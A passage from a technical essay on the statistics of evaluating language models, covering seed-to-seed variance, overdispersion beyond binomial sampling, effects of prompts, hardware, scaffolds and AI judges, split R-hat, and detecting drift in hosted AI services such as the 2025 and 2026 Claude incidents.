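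*DERELAB* also tested whether any seed gave systematically different results, and found no significant difference for any of the 16 combinations (the smallest p-value was 0.07). This is consistent with the test sets being random samples of the same kind, but they can still be too small to rank similar models reliably. On the other kind of reasoning, two Gemma models averaged 79.1% and 79.0% over the 20 seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.6 points, so which one scores higher on a single test set is close to random.

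Since all the models ran on the same test sets, an evaluator could compare two models by calculating the difference between their scores on each set. A set that is unusually hard for both models lowers both scores, so the difference may vary less from set to set than the separate scores suggest.

### More variation than binomial sampling predicts

The simplest model of repeated attempts is binomial sampling, where every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Treating ten runs of 30 items as 300 independent results can overstate the evidence that two models differ. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains why. Suppose model A solves five items that B misses, and B solves two that A misses. With one run, a test of whether the models differ gives a p-value of 0.45. If nine more runs have exactly the same results, the counts become 50 and 20 and the p-value falls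 below 0.001, although the evaluator has learned nothing new about the models. The same paper notes that one public index runs a 30-problem mathematics test ten times, so someone analyzing its results could easily make this mistake.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, looked for departures from binomial sampling in results from AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. They began with a Rasch model, which predicts the chance of success from one ability per system and one difficulty per item. They then extended it to a beta-binomial model by adding a parameter that lets the number of successes vary more than a binomial distribution allows. The extended model fitted both benchmarks much better. The ranking of systems hardly changed, but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

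*HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems look for known security flaws in software, gave a similar result. The paper scores statistical models on a logarithmic scale by how well they predict results left out of the fit. The beta-binomial model scored 155 higher than the binomial model, with a standard error of 21. The paper concludes that repeated attempts are more correlated than binomial sampling allows.

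Each pairing of system and item may have its own fixed chance of success, which would explain this more simply than one attempt influencing the next. Suppose two systems have equal ability, and the Rasch model gives each a 50% chance on some item. One solves it every time because it suits that system's strengths, and the other never does. Relative to the prediction, each system's attempts look perfectly correlated, even though no attempt affected another. A beta-binomial distribution results when these fixed chances are drawn from a beta distribution and the attempts are independent given those chances. *HoF-Bench* also tried letting some flaws separate strong and weak systems better than others, which did not improve the predictions. This makes that kind of difference between flaws a less likely explanation, but systems could still have different specialities.

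The extra variation in these studies is in the number of successes per item, and it makes the total score vary less from run to run. If a system almost always solves some items and almost always fails the rest, most of its score is the same each time. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their programming problems, where the fitted chances of success were concentrated near 0 and 1. In the data from Bjarnason and colleagues, all twelve standard deviations are below the binomial value for equally hard items.

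So the same results can vary more from item to item than binomial sampling predicts, and less from run to run. An evaluator who assumes binomial sampling will then be too confident about the system's general ability, and will calculate error bars that are too wide for a repeat on the same items. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) shows that more repetitions reduce the noise within each item but not the variation in difficulty between items.

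### Whether the runs were independent

Runs that share equipment can affect one another, although Bjarnason and colleagues call theirs independent. An agent might leave behind a file that helps or confuses the next agent, or a busy server might cause more timeouts throughout one run than another.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in real business software, such as accounting and project-management systems, where a record that one agent creates would otherwise remain for the next. It restores the software to a fixed initial state before every task and locks its version, configuration and starting data. This removes shared tool state, but not a shared model server.

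If something affected a whole run, such as a spell of timeouts, scores would vary more between runs than independent attempts allow. The published figures make a rough check possible. From pass^5 or pass@5, one can estimate the share of variance due to item difficulty, as above, and then calculate the standard deviation that independent attempts would produce:

| Configuration | Share due to difficulty | Expected standard deviation | Actual |
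|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 to 0.62 | 1.3 to 1.4 points | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent, temperature 0.2 | 0.71 to 0.73 | 1.1 to 1.2 points | 1.1 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym, temperature 0 | About 0.50 | 1.5 points | 1.7 |

With ten runs, chance alone moves an estimated standard deviation by about a quarter in either direction, so all three results are consistent with independent attempts. A small effect shared by all attempts in a run could still go unnoticed.

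Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 is the most suspicious of the twelve configurations. The largest gain in any configuration from one attempt to the best of five was 24.9 points. If Qwen3-32B gained no more than that, and its items' chances of success follow a beta distribution, independent attempts would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 points. The observed standard deviation was 1.8 points. Chance would produce a value this high about one time in eight, which is not surprising for the noisiest of twelve configurations.

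This check can miss answers reused from earlier runs. If a server stored the answers from the first run and returned some of them in later runs, the scores would vary less, but the affected items would also have the same result every time, as if they were always easy or always hard. The estimated share due to difficulty would rise, and the expected standard deviation would fall along with the actual one. Ordinary prompt caches are less of a concern, because they store calculations for the beginning of a prompt and the model still generates a new answer. To rule out stored answers, the evaluator would have to turn off that kind of caching or check the server's logs.

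## Experiments that change the prompt, machine, judge or training run

Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs of the same setup. People who rely on a score usually need it to hold in other setups, such as with another reasonable prompt, on another company's servers or with another judge. Agreement across seeds often doesn't predict whether it will. Also, some differences that look like effects of a new condition are no larger than the variation between seeds.

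### Prompt wording

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) treats each version of a benchmark prompt as a random draw from the set of all prompts with the same meaning. The set includes paraphrases as well as changes such as different labels for the answer options or extra spaces. The paper defines an evaluation as reliable if its average over n prompts has at least a 90% chance of being within 1 point of the average over the whole set, with a similar condition for the variance. Meeting the condition for the average takes about 11 prompts if scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, and about 43 if the standard deviation is 4 points.

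Lior and colleagues find n by testing a reference model on 100 prompts and checking how far the results from smaller random subsets are from the result for all 100. They found that n depended on both the model and the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many prompts as the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so an evaluator could use the cheaper model to choose a safe number.

Lior and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks, and the models' ranges of scores often overlapped so much that there was no clear winner. The ranges can overlap even if every prompt ranks the models in the same order, because a wording that lowers one model's score may also lower the others'. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between seeds for a single prompt, so it is unclear how much of the variation is due to the wording.

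The research group Epoch AI tested the open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by a similar amount. A real effect of two or three points could easily go unnoticed in a test this small, but there is no sign of a large one. Epoch AI says that prompts mattered more for older models.

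Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, found the opposite pattern, with almost no variation between runs of the same prompt and a large effect of wording. Three models received a table of statistics on genes and had to list the top 20 from a borderline group. Each model ran ten times with each of two similar prompts. Riasat compared the lists from the two prompts with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes in both lists by the number in at least one. The index was 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (17 genes in common) and 0.08 for Gemini 3 (three genes in common).

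The prompts were not quite equivalent, since one emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised effect size. Changing the list would have been correct if the emphasis was treated as an instruction. Either way, the ten near-identical runs did not show that Gemini's answer depended on the emphasis.

### Decoding settings and hardware

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics benchmarks. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15 is probably a gap between the best and worst runs, because independent attempts at the 30 problems of AIME'24 can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. In their later comparison of more models, with ten seeds each, most standard deviations on AIME'24 were between 3 and 7 points.

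They then changed the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, a setting that excludes the least probable tokens from the draw, moved them by up to 8 points. Some of this is seed noise, since eleven averages of ten runs typically span about 6 points by chance if single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points. The temperature effect is well above that range, but the top_p effect is not clearly above it.

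Higher temperatures raised peak scores but made scores less repeatable. An evaluator who chose the temperature with the best agreement between seeds would therefore tend to choose one where the model performs worse.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different graphics processors and memory. One model's average on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between clusters, and another's by up to 6. If we again assume ten runs per average and a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest averages from five identical clusters would differ by at least 8 points about one time in 40 and by at least 6 points about one time in six. So the 8-point difference is moderate evidence of a hardware effect, and the 6-point difference is weak evidence.

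Moving to a different processor may change only the rounding. The move then acts like a new seed, and the difference between the machines' average scores shrinks as the number of runs grows. If one machine has too little memory and cuts off long answers, the difference remains however many runs are added. An evaluator needs many seeds on each machine to tell these cases apart.

The same caution applies to their comparison of two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy. One model averaged 26.6% with both, while another averaged 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. Each average covers only three seeds, so the 4.5-point gap could be chance.

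### Containers, scaffolds and providers

Coding agents usually work in a container, an isolated environment with limits on memory and processing power. Anthropic measured the effect of these limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026). According to a Chinese copy of the article, *infrastructure noise agentic coding evals* (2026), scores with the most and the fewest resources differed by 6 points (p < 0.01). gu-log's blog post about the article, *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), gives an ordinary sampling interval of 1 to 2 points for comparison and advises scepticism about gaps of less than 3 points between models.

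Tripling the resources reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the gain in score was within the noise (p = 0.40). Fewer crashes may therefore explain only part of the 6 points. Extra memory can also allow some approaches to succeed that would otherwise fail, which makes the test easier. An evaluator who used the same container for every seed would not detect these effects.

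Terminal-Bench's developers adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that did not affect the final results. This removes one source of disagreement between laboratories, as long as they all enforce the limits the same way.

Changing the scaffold can affect scores much more. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2's average scores in the two scaffolds differed by 29 points. An evaluator who had tried only one scaffold would have seen ten closely matching scores and no sign of that gap.

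Epoch AI also ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies, four times each, and found differences between companies for every model. Many of these differences came from faults in the service. Some companies returned empty or cut-off answers, and some refused requests when they received too many. Epoch AI counted those refusals as failed items in this test. Some of these faults come and go with traffic, so runs made close together may agree only because they met the same conditions.

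### Training and calibration seeds

Repeating an evaluation with new sampling seeds tests only one trained model, so it cannot show whether training again would give the same result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs that fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and differed only in the training seed. The resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-item test. Because decoding was greedy, repeated evaluations of the second model would have kept giving about 68.7%.

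This 7.7-point range was larger than every measured effect of training data or method. For example, choosing training examples for the quality of their reasoning gave 69.5%, against 69.0% for a random choice. With three runs, the standard deviation of 4.4 points is very uncertain (95% interval 2.3 to 27.7 points). If it is right, detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 training seeds per method, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. One difference between training methods, of 6.9 points across 15 separately trained models, was statistically significant (p = 0.0008).

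Two other measures hardly changed with the seed. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their median reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers missing the requested final line varied, at 10%, 41% and 3%, and the model at 41% was also the one with the low score. Calling this training method stable or unstable without naming the measure would be misleading.

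Seeds can also affect a comparison between ways of compressing a model. GPTQ and AWQ both store a model's weights with fewer bits, and use a sample of ordinary text, called calibration data, to decide how to round the weights. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared the two methods at 4 bits on four models and two benchmarks. Singh used five seeds to select different sets of 128 calibration passages, and gave both methods the same set for each seed.

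In five of the eight comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the seed. In seven, at least one method's scores varied across seeds by at least as much as the gap between the two methods' averages. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of grade-school math problems, the averages were 0.58 points apart, while GPTQ's scores spanned 4.8 points and AWQ's spanned 3.5.

If two methods were equally good, the same one would win on all five seeds only one time in 16. The changes of winner between Singh's seeds therefore mostly show that the methods were close compared with the calibration noise. The five-seed averages were steadier. When Singh resampled the seeds and items, the order of the averages reversed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight comparisons. Where the gap was large, at 9.7 points, the same method won on all five seeds.

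### Answers that are stable but wrong

Riasat also compared the models' gene lists with the output of DESeq2, a standard statistical program for such data. In the borderline task, each model gave the same list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched DESeq2's exactly. GPT-5.2's list had a Jaccard index of 0.14 with DESeq2's, which would mean about five shared genes if both lists had 20. Claude's list shared no genes with DESeq2's.

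Claude also scored 0.00 on the simplest task, listing the genes below a given threshold, while the other two models scored 1.00. In another task, Claude named 20 genes per run that were not in the table. The model may have failed to read the table, or the table may not have reached it properly. Riasat attributes the invented names to the model, but ten identical answers fit either explanation equally well.

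If each gene in the table is an item, scored by whether the model is right about including it, identical runs give an item-level R-hat just below 1, whether the list is perfect or entirely wrong. When the list is wrong, the runs resemble chains all stuck at the same wrong peak.

The evaluator's software can also cause a stable error. While preparing the compression experiments, Singh found that changing the rule for extracting final answers raised one model's score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. The extraction error would have affected every seed. Epoch AI found another example at Amazon Bedrock, a hosting service that did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason. The model therefore performed the same at its low, medium and high reasoning levels, which someone could have mistaken for robustness.

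### How far AI judges agree

When a language model grades the answers, repeating the grading shows only how consistent its grades are. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four AI judges repeatedly answer yes/no questions about human resources texts, such as whether a performance review had at most 200 words. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. The reasons varied much more, and for questions that involved counting, the most common reason appeared in as few as 19% of the runs.

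That 19% is less alarming than it sounds, because Shergadwala's method treats "155 words" and "156 words" as different reasons, even though both support the same verdict on a 200-word limit. But the same miscounting could change the verdict on a 199-word text, so high agreement on easy cases may not hold for borderline ones.

Agreement between different judges is stronger evidence, but the judges can still share a bias or an interpretation. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers to mock Thai bar exam questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.77 for the three main AI judges and 0.36 for the examiners.

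The difference came from one of the three exam questions. The official grading rules don't specify the mark for a correct conclusion that fails to cite the decisive section of the law. On three such answers, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the AI judges, 22 gave at least 5 points on average, and none consistently marked as low as the third examiner. For the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups.

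Three disputed answers and one strict examiner are weak evidence about AI judges in general, but they show how a panel of AI judges can make a mark look settled when qualified people disagree about it. Choosing the judge that agrees best with the examiners' average would not help, because the average is already closer to the majority's marks.

*Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives a clearer example of a result that depended on the judge. Li and Shi built voice agents that keep reasoning while they listen and speak, and compared them with ordinary versions. An AI judge preferred the continuous reasoning for all seven models, by up to 8.4%, and the difference was statistically significant for five. A second judge from a different model family scored the same transcripts and preferred the ordinary version for all seven. The two judges' rankings of the models were almost uncorrelated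 (0.07).

Li and Shi also hid the reasoning from the first judge, so that it saw only what a user would hear. Most of the advantage disappeared for six of the seven models, apparently because the judge had been rewarding the visible reasoning. More conversations with new seeds would have made the estimate of the advantage more precise but no more valid.

### What repeated seeds can rule out

Repeated seeds are still useful. Li and Shi also trained a model with three seeds on tasks that have exact answers, so they needed no AI judge. The original model completed 48% of the tasks, and the trained models averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even with only three runs, the 95% interval for the average is about 61% to 85%, well above 48%, so a lucky training seed is not a plausible explanation for the gain. The method also worked on a second, smaller model, which is evidence of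 robustness that seeds alone could not have provided.

In the Greek experiment, the model did not reason in Greek in any of 1,000 answers to Greek questions before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the median share of Greek letters in its reasoning rounded to 100% for all three training seeds.

A reported gain can also disappear when results are averaged over several seeds. OpenRS's developers reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on some mathematics benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model with ten seeds and measured average scores of 28.9% to 31.3% for three OpenRS models on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the model the developers started from. They found no statistically significant improvement.

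Split R-hat across seeds can test stability only if changing the seed changes something in the run. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lists three seeds for its evaluations at temperature 0, but explains that they only label the runs, so agreement between them can't rule out luck in sampling.

### Dispersed starting points for an evaluation

Gelman and Rubin recommend starting chains far apart. A fairly direct equivalent here is to deliberately vary the conditions that might affect the result, such as the prompt, scaffold, container, hosting company and judge. If the claim is about a training method, the training seed should vary too. The chains in R-hat would then represent different conditions instead of repetitions of one.

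This makes R-hat sensitive to the right kind of difference, but the item-level version remains very lenient. The table below gives approximate values with each condition as one chain:

| What changed | Scores | Item-level R-hat |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed, Greek test | 68.7%, 76.2%, 76.4% | 1.004 |
| Container resources, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points apart | Below 1.01 |
| Scaffold, Devstral-2 | 34.9%, 63.5% | 1.08 |
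| Answer-extraction rule, Singh's model | 23.2%, 56.6% | 1.12 |

The value for containers holds if the average score is between about 10% and 90%. The cut-off of 1.01 misses the training and container effects. The old cut-off of 1.1 also misses a scaffold change that nearly halves the score. Score-level R-hat can be too large to interpret. With ten runs per scaffold as the draws, it is about 15 for Devstral-2, which shows only that the scaffolds' scores differ. The 29-point difference is easier to understand than either R-hat value.

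Each condition still needs several seeds, just as each starting point in nested R-hat has a group of chains. With one run per machine, for instance, an evaluator could mistake seed noise for a hardware effect.

How far apart the conditions should be depends on the claim. Lior and colleagues' random prompts suit a claim about average performance over reasonable wordings. Anthropic's comparison of the largest and smallest allocations suits a search for any effect, and takes fewer runs than testing many intermediate sizes. If the extremes agree, the sizes between them probably do too, assuming the effect doesn't rise and then fall.

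A large difference between conditions also isn't a reason to run the system for longer, the way a high R-hat is in Markov chain Monte Carlo. Devstral-2 has a different success rate in each of two scaffolds, and more runs will only measure each rate more precisely. The evaluator can choose one scaffold and limit the claim to it, or report the results for both. Averaging them makes sense only if people will use the model in a similar mix of scaffolds.

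## Drift in deployed AI services and what splitting can detect

Split R-hat can detect a change that affects every series of runs at once, which plain R-hat misses. In a hosted service, such a change can come from the model, the software that runs it or the product built around it. Whether split R-hat would have detected the changes in two documented episodes at Anthropic depends on when and how the evaluator ran the tests.

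### Three faults in serving Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025, users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the company found three unrelated faults. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. A wrong setting on other servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and of Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. For almost two weeks, a compiler bug also disrupted the step that picks out the most probable tokens in Haiku 3.5.

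The routing error lasted longest. According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), it ran from 5 August to 4 September and affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests at first, then more from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The faults affected Anthropic's API, which other programs use to send requests to a model, so an ordinary benchmark could have detected them. Suppose misrouting a request cut its chance of success from 60% to 30%. The average score would fall by about 5 points if 16% of requests were misrouted, but by only 0.3 points if 1% were, which almost no evaluator could distinguish from noise. To detect the routing error, an evaluation of Sonnet 4 would therefore have needed runs from both before and after 29 August, and an evaluation of only Haiku 3.5 would have missed it.

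*Anthropic full postmortem* (timkellogg.me, 2025) reports that the routing was also "sticky", so once a session went to the wrong server, its later requests went there too. If each series of runs used one long session, some series could have been worse throughout while others were unaffected. That would look like disagreement between seeds, which plain R-hat could detect.

### Changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

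Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. After weeks of complaints about its quality, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed them to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
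| A new instruction limited the length of the model's messages | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic doesn't give the share of users that each change affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the API and the model weights stayed the same. An evaluator who sent benchmark items directly to the API would have correctly found that the API's scores were stable.

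Even evaluations that ran Claude Code itself would have missed some of the changes. The lower default effort would show up only if the evaluator left that setting unchanged. The deletion bug occurred only in sessions that had paused for over an hour, and benchmark runs rarely pause that long. The length limit could affect any coding task, but it lasted only four days. Anthropic found no problem with it in tests before release, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

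Keeping an old version of Claude Code for the whole evaluation would probably have avoided the length limit, since Anthropic introduced and removed the limit in new releases. But the results would then apply to a product that most users no longer had.

### How often hosted models change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and widely cited study, reported that GPT-4 identified prime numbers with 84% accuracy in its March 2023 version and 51% in its June version. Because these were two named versions, the drop doesn't show that a fixed version drifts.

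In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints, each one model at one hosting company, every hour for over four months to look for changes in the service behind a fixed model name. Each request sent the letter "x" and asked for a single token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over 24 hours and compared each average with the next.

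They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about a 5% chance of a change during a 20-day evaluation. The rate ranged from none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 per year at Fireworks. Two of the companies they asked about earlier suspected changes did not reply, and two declined to give details.

Many APIs don't return probabilities. To detect changes in these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature 0. The endpoint returns sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers sampled 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together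 AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Both methods are much more sensitive than a benchmark score. In laboratory tests, they could often detect a single step of additional training, which might not affect any benchmark. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the benchmark, but not evidence that the score has changed. *You've Changed* (2025) takes a similar approach with features of longer texts, such as word count. It compares samples from two dates using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two samples' shares of values below any given point.

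Repeating an actual benchmark is more expensive. According to Chauvin and colleagues, DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred everyday tasks at 2 a.m. Eastern time, daily for most models. From 17 to 31 August 2026, no model showed a consistent trend, but the ranking kept changing. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August.

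The researchers suggest models may both improve and get worse after release, but ordinary sampling noise could explain the ranking swaps. If about three quarters of the variance comes from item difficulty, as in Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, the score from a run of this size has a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, so the weaker model would come out ahead more than a third of the time. GardenBench would need several runs per day to separate daily changes from noise. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT each question three times a day, and averaging the three answers reduced the fluctuations in its daily results.

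### Possible daily and weekly cycles

A service's quality could also rise and fall in a regular cycle, for example if the company used a faster but less accurate version of the model at busy times. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff looked for such cycles in a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026). They asked it the same physics question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, and scored each answer from 0 to 1.

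The series had no overall trend, but when they broke it down into regular waves, six frequencies exceeded the level expected by chance. They attribute these to a daily rhythm that varies over the week, and report that it explains 20% of the variance and moves the average mark by up to 0.14.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The analysis applied a 5% threshold separately to about 88 frequencies, so about four should pass by chance. The total variance is also barely larger than independent answers from an unchanging model would produce, which leaves almost nothing for a cycle to explain. The power in the six waves adds up to 0.00139, and if this is 20.3% of the variance, the ten-answer averages had a variance of about 0.0069. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.26²/10 = 0.0068 even if the model never changed.

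Chauvin and colleagues also monitored this version of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 and detected no change, although averaging over 24 hours would hide a daily cycle. Tschisgale and Wulff's advice to spread measurements evenly over whole weeks is still sensible, because nobody knows in advance whether a service has such cycles.

### An example with 20 daily scores

This example is invented, and its figures are new calculations from the R-hat formula. An evaluator runs four series in parallel, each with one complete run a day for 20 days. Run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. After day 10, the system's true score falls by 3 points in all four series.

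Without splitting, the fall becomes part of the variation within each series. Half of the days are 1.5 points above the series average and half are 1.5 points below it, which adds 20 × 1.5²/19 = 2.37 to the noise variance of 2.25. W is therefore 4.62. The four averages differ only through noise, with a variance of 2.25/20 = 0.11, so

R-hat = √(19/20 + 0.11/4.62) = 0.99.

Splitting gives eight half-series of ten days. W is now just the noise, 2.25. Four of the averages are 1.5 points above the overall mean and four are 1.5 points below it, which gives a variance of 8 × 1.5²/7 = 2.57. Noise adds 2.25/10 = 0.225, for a total of 2.80, so

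split R-hat = √(9/10 + 2.80/2.25) = 1.46.

At a cut-off of 1.1, the test would detect a fall of about 1.3 points half the time, again with far fewer false alarms than at 1.01.

But this example is close to ideal for splitting, because the fall comes exactly halfway through. Other patterns give the following typical values:

| What happens to all four series | Plain R-hat | Split R-hat |
|---|---|---|
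| 3-point fall after day 10 | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| Steady decline of 3 points over the 20 days | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| 3-point fall after day 15 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| 3-point fall after day 18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 points lower on every second day | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 3 points lower from day 6 to day 15 only | 0.99 | 0.97 |

In the last two rows, each half contains five good days and five bad ones. The halves have the same average, so split R-hat misses a difference that is obvious from the scores. A temporary fault is probably more realistic than a permanent fall, since companies usually repair their services.

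### How the schedule changes the result

Split R-hat can depend heavily on the starting date, as the routing error of 2025 illustrates. Suppose the error lowered scores by 3 points from 29 August to 4 September and had no noticeable effect before that. If the four series ran from 19 August to 7 September, all seven bad days would fall in the second half, and split R-hat would be about 1.16. If the series started three days later, three bad days would fall in the first half and four in the second, and split R-hat would be 0.98.

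Comparing runs within a series cannot detect a change that happened before the first run or after the last one. Someone who ran Claude Code at its default settings from 5 to 24 March 2026 would have had medium reasoning effort every day. Their scores could have been steady throughout that period and still have differed from scores in February.

The order of the runs matters too. Suppose the evaluator in the example makes four runs a day and completes one series before starting the next. The first two series then finish by day 10, before the fall, and the other two come after it. Plain R-hat is now 1.53, which makes it look as though two seeds are better than the other two. Split R-hat is still 1.46 because there are still four high half-series and four low ones. So the evaluator can't tell from a high split R-hat alone whether the results differ because of the seeds or because the service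 changed.

Running the seeds in parallel solves this problem. Each day, the evaluator runs every seed once, in a new random order and at varying times. A change that affects the whole service then shows up as a difference between days, while a lasting difference between seeds shows up within each day.

The halves should also contain the same days of the week. If a 20-day series starts on a Saturday, the first half has four weekend days and the second has two. A 14-day or 28-day series splits into halves of whole weeks.

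### Finding the cause of a change

Evaluators should record the time of every request, not just of every run. They can then compare the results with a company's incident reports and split the series at a known date, such as 29 August 2025, instead of at the midpoint. Timestamps also show whether the service processed the items in the intended order.

Repeating a small set of anchor items at the start and end of every run helps the evaluator distinguish drift from a false alarm caused by harder items coming later in the list. If the system does worse on the later items but equally well on both passes through the anchors, the order is the likely explanation. The anchors should include items that the system solves only some of the time, because a slight decline may not affect items it always solves. A single pass through a few dozen anchors is very noisy, so the evaluator needs to average many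 passes.

The evaluator can check whether a tool has changed by replaying a fixed list of commands without the model and comparing the results. The evaluator can also run an open model on their own machine as a control. If its score falls on the same day as the deployed service's, the cause is probably in the evaluation software. For an agent like Claude Code, the evaluator could also send some items directly to the API. In March 2026, this comparison could have shown that the problem was in the product, not the model.

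Evaluators need to record failed requests separately from wrong answers. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported an increase in request errors on 27 November, although its title suggests worse answers. A month earlier, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) initially gave no cause, so an evaluator could not have told from that notice whether requests were failing or answers had become worse.

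GardenBench counts any answer that takes more than five minutes as a failure, since a slow answer is of little use to someone with a simple question. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and timed out on 8% of its tasks. If the timeouts disappeared and the model did as well on those tasks as on the others, its score would rise to about 65% even though its answers were no better. In their 2026 experiment, Chauvin and colleagues repeated requests that a rate limit had blocked. This keeps those failures out of the results but delays the requests, which is another reason to record the time of each one.

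### Plots, control charts and change-point tests

The simplest alternative to split R-hat is a plot of the scores against time, with one line for each series. In the example, a plot would show when the scores fell and that all four series fell together. It would also show the alternating days and the temporary fault that split R-hat misses. But people can see patterns in random noise, and nobody can inspect plots for hundreds of endpoints every day.

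A control chart adds a rule for raising an alarm. The evaluator calculates the mean and standard deviation during a period when the service was working normally, then draws limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. In the example, the average of the four daily scores has a standard deviation of 1.5/√4 = 0.75 points, so the lower limit is 2.25 points below normal. After the 3-point fall, each daily average has an 84% chance of being below this limit. The evaluator would probably detect the fall on day 11, but would have to wait until day 20 to use the split in the example.

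Whether the chart raises an alarm depends on which days the evaluator treats as normal. If the evaluator calculated the limits from all 20 days, the fall would increase the standard deviation to about 1.7 points and the chart would probably raise no alarm. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 system uses a running mean and standard deviation over the latest 100 comparisons, and requires a jump of at least 12 standard deviations. The running calculation adapts to noisy endpoints but could miss a very slow decline, because each day is almost the same as the one before.

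A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) is more sensitive to small, lasting changes than an ordinary control chart. It adds up how far each score is below normal, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative. If the daily average falls by one standard deviation, or 0.75 points in the example, an ordinary control chart takes about 44 days on average to raise an alarm, while a CUSUM with common settings takes about ten. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as a possible improvement to their method.

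A change-point test looks back over a finished series. It divides the series after day 1, then after day 2 and so on, and finds the date with the largest difference between the earlier and later averages, relative to the noise. Because the test tries many dates, the largest difference will be fairly big even if nothing has changed. The evaluator can allow for this by repeating the search on many copies of the series with the days shuffled.

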